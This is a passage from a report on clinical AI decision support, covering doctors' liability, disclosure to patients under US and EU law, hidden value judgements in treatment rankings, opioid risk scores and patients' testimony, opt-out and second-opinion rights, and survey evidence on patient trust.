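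Lawton and colleagues want AI tools to give clinicians information rather than recommendations until product liability law changes. Most of the clinicians in their study preferred this, and it would spare doctors from rejecting an explicit recommendation. This approach would help less when the software flags abnormalities. In Bernstein's experiments, the software only marked a scan as abnormal, and most participants still held the radiologist liable for dismissing the flag.

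Hospitals can change what doctors record without waiting for new laws. A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag could write "calcified spot, unchanged since 2021", which takes a few seconds and gives a court evidence of her reasoning from before anyone knew the outcome. The note would also help the next doctor who reads the scan. Neither of Bernstein's experiments tested written reasons, but participants were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan twice, so it is plausible that written reasons would also reduce blame.

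If a hospital asks for reasons only when doctors reject the software's advice, agreeing becomes quicker, and a tired doctor will agree more often. The hospital could instead ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the software's, then give a short reason if the two differ, whichever one they adopt. If this took 20 seconds a scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans in a shift would spend about 20 minutes on it, which the hospital would have to allow for in the rota.

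## What control patients keep

A doctor can have effective control of a diagnosis without her patient knowing that the hospital uses diagnostic software. She has that control if she reads the scan before seeing the software's result, compares the result with her own reading and writes down her reasons. The patient's control depends on what she tells him, what she asks him and what he can refuse.

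Patients have autonomy in diagnosis when they can know what shaped the diagnosis, contribute their own account and values, and accept or refuse what follows. Clinicians can keep control while a patient loses all three abilities. Suppose software uses a prostate scan to estimate how likely a man is to have a cancer that needs treatment. After long discussion, a hospital's urologists agree to offer a biopsy when the estimate is above 10%. One man's estimate is 7%. His urologist examines the scan herself, agrees with the estimate, and writes to tell him that he needs no further tests.

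By the formula for treatment thresholds, a 10% cut-off suits someone for whom the benefit of finding such a cancer is nine times the harm of a needless biopsy. This man watched his father die of the disease, and for him the benefit is twenty times the harm. His threshold is therefore just under 5%, and he would have wanted the biopsy. The urologists set the rule, checked the software's estimate and could have overridden it. He still had the right to refuse a biopsy, but that didn't help him get one, and nobody told him it was an option.

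### The "one input" argument against disclosure

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing his prostate. The doctor explains the operation, its benefits and its risks, but not that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis. Cohen concludes that US law usually does not require her to tell him about the AI.

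About half of US states require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and the others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Doctors draw on lectures they partly remember, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list these sources. Cohen thinks neither standard is likely to require doctors to mention software if it is one more input of this kind. By the same reasoning, a patient who agrees to a blood test does not separately agree to the use of the laboratory analyser.

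Cohen also draws on a New Jersey case in which the court let a man sue after a different surgeon from the one he had chosen operated on him. A patient might similarly object if software made the diagnosis instead of his chosen doctor. Cohen finds this comparison stronger when the doctor adopts the output automatically than when it is just one input. He also imagines a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any patient would want to know about that, but tested software is different, even if the doctor cannot explain it. On that reasoning, a patient whose doctor used a general-purpose chatbot has a stronger claim to be told than one whose doctor used a regulated device.

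Cohen considers a legal claim more plausible if the software is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision or serves a goal other than the patient's health, such as saving money. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks is also in a weaker position. Even then, the patient has to prove that an undisclosed risk came about and that he or a prudent person in his position would have refused. Some states also apply the duty to disclose only to surgery and other invasive procedures, which leaves out most diagnosis.

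The argument against disclosure therefore relies on the software being only one input, but in the lung example even a weak input could decide whether a man had surgery. Cohen's exception for an outsized role may cover many decisions that look routine, and a doctor often cannot tell which ones unless she wrote down her own view before seeing the software's result. If she favoured a repeat scan before she saw the flag and surgery afterwards, the software changed her recommendation, and the patient has good reason to know. He would learn much less from hearing about software that left her view unchanged. Hospitals that record the doctor's view before and after she sees the result could use a change between the two as a simple test for when to tell patients.

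### What to tell patients, and when

In *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello and two Stanford colleagues proposed a framework for AI tools that clinicians oversee. They accept that doctors seldom mention older aids, such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, but argue that many patients would think differently about AI-guided care, which could make the use of AI legally material. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes their evidence from recent surveys, in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

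The framework depends on two questions, which Mello sets out for clinicians in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, including how likely an error is to reach the patient. The second is whether patients can use the information to protect their interests, by opting out or acting differently. When a hospital does tell patients about a tool, Mello wants it to explain what the tool does, roughly how it works, the clinician's role, why the hospital thinks the tool improves care and how it monitors performance. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the researchers think hospitals should not disclose everything, since that would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

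The second question works well for two of this report's main examples. A patient who knows that his doctor used a risk calculator can ask to see the figure and decide whether a statin is worth it to him. If the doctor typed his history into a language model, he can check that she included the tablets he stopped taking. But a patient with a suspected stroke can do almost nothing with the knowledge that software read his scan.

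The hospital often determines whether a patient can opt out of AI decision support. If it buys software that can't be switched off for individual patients, they can't opt out, and that purchasing decision also weakens the case for telling them about the software. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) distinguishes tools that patients have a real choice about from those built into the clinic. Telling patients about a built-in tool is no substitute for making sure it works.

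The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects the view that clinicians have an ethical duty to disclose their use of machine learning. He warns that mandatory disclosure could help others avoid accountability for harm from improper uses of the software. A hospital could point to a sentence in its admission forms and claim that the patient had accepted the risk. This is a good reason to deny such notices any legal effect on liability, but it doesn't justify keeping patients uninformed.

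In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) argue that using an AI tool differs from asking a colleague. Doctors choose to consult a colleague, but hospitals almost always push AI tools on doctors who did not request them, and the tools typically prompt an action. Stein and colleagues propose a general notice to patients for low-risk tools, a simple yes or no for intermediate ones and full informed consent for high-risk ones. They would put a tool in the top group if it had a high risk of automation bias, because doctors might then oversee it in name only. Since doctors in the experiments often followed wrong advice, hospitals might need consent for many tools they now consider routine. To identify those tools, hospitals would have to measure how often their own doctors catch errors.

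### Two patients, one ranking

A patient who knows that his doctor used software may still not know whose priorities it reflects. McDougall (2019) raised this problem in *Computer knows best?*, which discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Ranking treatments requires weighing outcomes against each other, such as a longer life against fewer side effects. McDougall argues that if these value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with a computer in the doctor's place.

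In a hypothetical case, two men have the same early prostate cancer, and the software predicts the same outcomes for both. Each can have surgery or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it grows. One man loses sleep over the cancer and considers its spread ten times as bad as lasting leakage of urine. The other, a swimming coach, considers it only twice as bad. Multiplying the risk of each outcome by how bad the man considers it, then adding the results, gives a rough score for the expected harm of each option.

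| | Surgery | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spreads within 15 years | 5 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Lasting leakage of urine | 24 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Harm score for the teacher | 74 | 100 |
| Harm score for the coach | 34 | 28 |

The teacher should choose surgery, and the coach should choose surveillance. Software that ranks treatments by how well they prevent spread would recommend surgery for both. Even if its predictions were perfectly accurate, that recommendation would be wrong for the coach.

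Because the software only advises, the doctor can reorder its list after talking to the patient, but only if she sees the predicted outcomes and not just a ranking. The timing is also a problem, because the clinician usually discusses the patient's values only after the software has made a recommendation that was supposed to depend on them. Lawton and colleagues describe the most common design as one in which software calculates a treatment from electronic data and recommends it to the clinician, who then talks to the patient and decides.

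McDougall also sees an opportunity for designers to build "value-flexible" software that responds to each patient's goals. A surgeon may not notice how much her own values affect what she recommends. A program could show the four risks in the table and let the coach see how the ranking changes with his answers. The weights would be uncertain, because people find it hard to judge how they would live with a condition they have never had. But his own rough guess about leakage is a better basis for the decision than a developer's guess about an average man.

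### When a score counts for more than the patient's word

A patient also knows facts about his illness that nobody else can supply. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads people to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. This is a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a person who knows things. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that risk scores can spread this injustice. Their example is NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids and shows the result to doctors and pharmacists.

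The inputs to the score are not fully public. According to one legal scholar, the problematic inputs include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. People in rural areas travel further for ordinary reasons. Seeing many doctors can look like shopping for drugs, but one study found that about 20% of the patients flagged for it had cancer. Because of a high score, one hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Her record later turned out to include medication for her pet.

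If the score is accurate, it is evidence, and some patients do lie to obtain opioids. A doctor can therefore believe a flagged patient slightly less than before without necessarily wronging him, but refusing to consider his answer is unjust. The woman could have explained the pet's prescription in one sentence, and somebody could have confirmed it with a call to the vet. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio worry that doctors use the score to decide whether the patient is trustworthy. Nothing he says can then correct the score, because it has already led the doctor to distrust him.

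Clinicians lose control here too. Doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score may face legal liability or lose their licence, so they have a strong reason not to listen to the patient. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that such a system is not under meaningful human control, because it cannot respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

They chose a case in which the patient's account is essential, and they accept that it matters less in radiology. There is also little evidence of how often scores lead clinicians to disregard what patients say. They cite a 2017 study in which clinicians reported refusing opioids to new patients with worrying prescription records, unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. These refusals show caution, some of it probably justified, as well as disbelief.

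Software that collects a patient's history can also leave out what the patient knows. For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in Britain, most of them from minority or marginalised groups, about medical AI. They discussed DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments that asks patients about their symptoms on a tablet and proposes possible conditions and tests for a clinician to approve. The participants' concerns included being heard. The researchers point out that a robotic triage system could fail someone who is hard of hearing or has a speech impediment. The clinician might then review a clear summary that omits the patient's most important symptom.

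### Refusing the software

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: patients rely on doctors to help them form and act on their own preferences, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about how such systems will affect society. The last reason doesn't concern the patient's own diagnosis, but patients are already allowed to refuse treatment for reasons their doctors think irrelevant.

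A patient's right to refuse an operation does not obviously include a right to choose the tools behind the advice. Patients cannot insist that a laboratory use an older analyser, for example. Whether a hospital could honour a refusal of AI also depends on where the software is used. A doctor can easily avoid entering a patient's history into a chatbot. But some scanners use AI to construct the image, so there may be no version without it, and a sepsis program built into the health record may recalculate every patient's score whenever a new result arrives. A hospital could hide that score from the doctor, but the program would still have processed the patient's data.

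Refusal can also leave a patient worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. For example, if a program moves flagged scans up the reading list, a patient who refused it will wait longer for his scan to be read. Stein and colleagues would let patients refuse even when this adds to their risk, but only after a full discussion of that risk, which for the stroke flag would take longer than reading the scan.

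A second opinion is easier to provide. In 2023 Ploug and Holm defended a right to one for patients whose diagnosis was supported by AI, and added that it might come from another independent AI system instead of a doctor. Keeping the second opinion independent is difficult because similar models can share mistakes. The hospital would also have to store the first program's marks separately and give the second reader the unmarked scan. If that reading takes ten minutes, a hospital could not offer it for every X-ray, but it could before removing a prostate or starting chemotherapy. This right would give patients more useful control than a general right to opt out, because it applies when they are deciding whether to accept treatment.

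### What patients say they want

Schaffernak and colleagues used their fictional eye consultations to test how AI affects patients' trust. In two experiments, 489 and then 570 members of the German public imagined being the patient in four consultations and rated their trust in the resulting decisions on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives the averages from the second experiment, which varied the type of support and its timing.

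| How the physician used AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 |
| Highlighted features, seen alongside the images | 5.51 |
| Highlighted features, seen after the physician's own assessment | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 4.87 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the physician's own assessment | 5.35 |

Trust fell below the level without AI only when the physician saw the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the images. Participants in that group were also more likely to think the provider would neglect their individual circumstances. The pattern was the same in all four consultations, including an emergency. In written comments, some participants wanted the doctor to commit to a diagnosis first so that a wrong suggestion would not influence it.

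What participants said they would do varied less than their trust. In the first experiment, the type of AI did not significantly change their willingness to follow the advice, and in the second it made a modest difference. This weakens the case that AI use is material to consent, because the legal test concerns patients' decisions, not their comfort. But every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action. Patients might care more about the software if it had contributed to a doctor's decision to do nothing, as in the case of the man with a 7% risk.

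The participants were about 25 on average and many were part-time students, so they may not resemble people with glaucoma. The researchers also excluded a third of the original respondents to the second experiment, mostly for misremembering how the physician had used AI, but including those who misremembered hardly changed the results. Patients' trust also doesn't measure the quality of their care. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the model's opinion first did at least as well as those who diagnosed first. A hospital could therefore gain patients' trust by having physicians diagnose first, without improving care.

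Surveys suggest that people want a human in charge. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (2025), Lewis, Groarke and colleagues found that 97% of 1,518 UK adults supported cancer diagnosis by a pathologist with AI assistance, while about 60% did not support diagnosis by AI alone. They ran the survey on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), Foresman, Biro and colleagues asked 17 people in a US focus group to rate their comfort with uses of AI from 1 to 5. Participants gave an average rating of 4.0 to software that checked a radiologist's reading and 1.7 to a virtual human that delivered a diagnosis without a doctor present.

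Patients who want to be told about AI do not necessarily want to avoid it. Stein and colleagues surveyed members of patient councils at nine US hospital sites and interviewed 20 of them. Most respondents were highly educated and nearly all were white. On a five-point scale, agreement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care averaged 4.5, while agreement that they should be able to opt out averaged 3.3. Opinion was more divided among the 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026). About 45% were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 45% were uncertain and 10% were unwilling. In interviews, some patients wanted more information so they could take part in decisions, and others preferred to rely on their doctors. A short notice with an offer to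 explain more would suit both groups.

Stein and colleagues also conclude that a doctor who overrules the software need not tell the patient, just as she would not list every conflicting test result. That is reasonable when she has found a clear error, such as a shadow caused by a necklace. It is less reasonable when the software flags possible cancer, she thinks cancer is unlikely, and the diagnosis is uncertain. The level of risk at which the patient would want to act may lie between the two estimates, and he cannot judge this if he hears only hers.

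### What the law requires

US consent doctrine has changed little since Cohen wrote. Law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that in most cases the doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI, though there are exceptions. Some new state laws require more.

Texas has the broadest rules for diagnosis. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners must tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. They must also review the records that AI creates. A second Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has required health care providers since January 2026 to disclose AI used in a service or treatment. They must do so by the date they first provide the service or treatment, or as soon as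 reasonably possible in an emergency. Neither law exempts AI on the grounds that it is only one input to a diagnosis, and neither gives patients a right to refuse its use.

California's approach to human review is almost the opposite. Since January 2025, messages written by generative AI to patients about clinical matters must carry a notice and explain how to reach a person. But a message needs no notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it, and the law does not cover software that advises a doctor. Utah's disclosure rules also concentrate on generative AI that people interact with directly. In Texas, a doctor who used a language model to reach a diagnosis would have to tell her patient, but these California and Utah rules would not require it.

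In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes emergency triage systems and software that classifies emergency calls, but not most diagnostic software, which is high-risk as a medical device. A caller whom software wrongly ranked as non-urgent might therefore have a right to an explanation that a man with a missed lung cancer lacks. A related duty to inform people that a listed system is in use will not apply until December 2027. The Act's oversight duties do cover medical devices, but they protect patients only indirectly.

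EU data protection law could matter more. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a loan. In 2025 it added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. No ruling has settled whether this reasoning covers a clinical score. If it does, a hospital could not avoid these rules simply by showing that a doctor made the final decision, and would need evidence of how she used the score.

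### Emergencies

A patient with a blocked brain artery may be unable to speak or understand a question. If nobody can speak for him and delay would cause serious harm, doctors may treat him on the presumption that he would agree. US law accordingly excuses doctors who fail to disclose a risk in an emergency. The same presumption can cover opening his skull or threading a catheter into his brain, so doctors do not need separate permission for the software that alerted them.

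The presumption is about what he would probably want, so evidence of what he does want overrides it. It also ends when the emergency ends. A woman who is awake in the emergency department with a suspected heart attack can answer questions while she waits for her second blood test. The doctor can use that time to tell her what the software suggests and ask whether it fits what she felt.

Participants in Stein and colleagues' interviews wanted to hear about AI well before a crisis. Hospitals could do this for patients they already know are at high risk. For example, a clinic that sees patients after a minor stroke could explain in five minutes that software will analyze their scan if they have another stroke, that a specialist will also examine it, and that they can record any treatment they would not want. Most emergency patients will not have had this conversation, and waiting-room posters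 cannot inform those who arrive unconscious.

When a patient could not take part in an emergency decision, the explanation has to come afterwards. He can no longer choose whether to have the operation, but he can learn that software flagged his scan, who checked it and whether the two agreed, or that the software missed the blockage and his treatment started late as a result. He can correct the record if the team acted on a wrong medication list. He can also say what he would want next time, and the doctor can record it where the next emergency team will see it.
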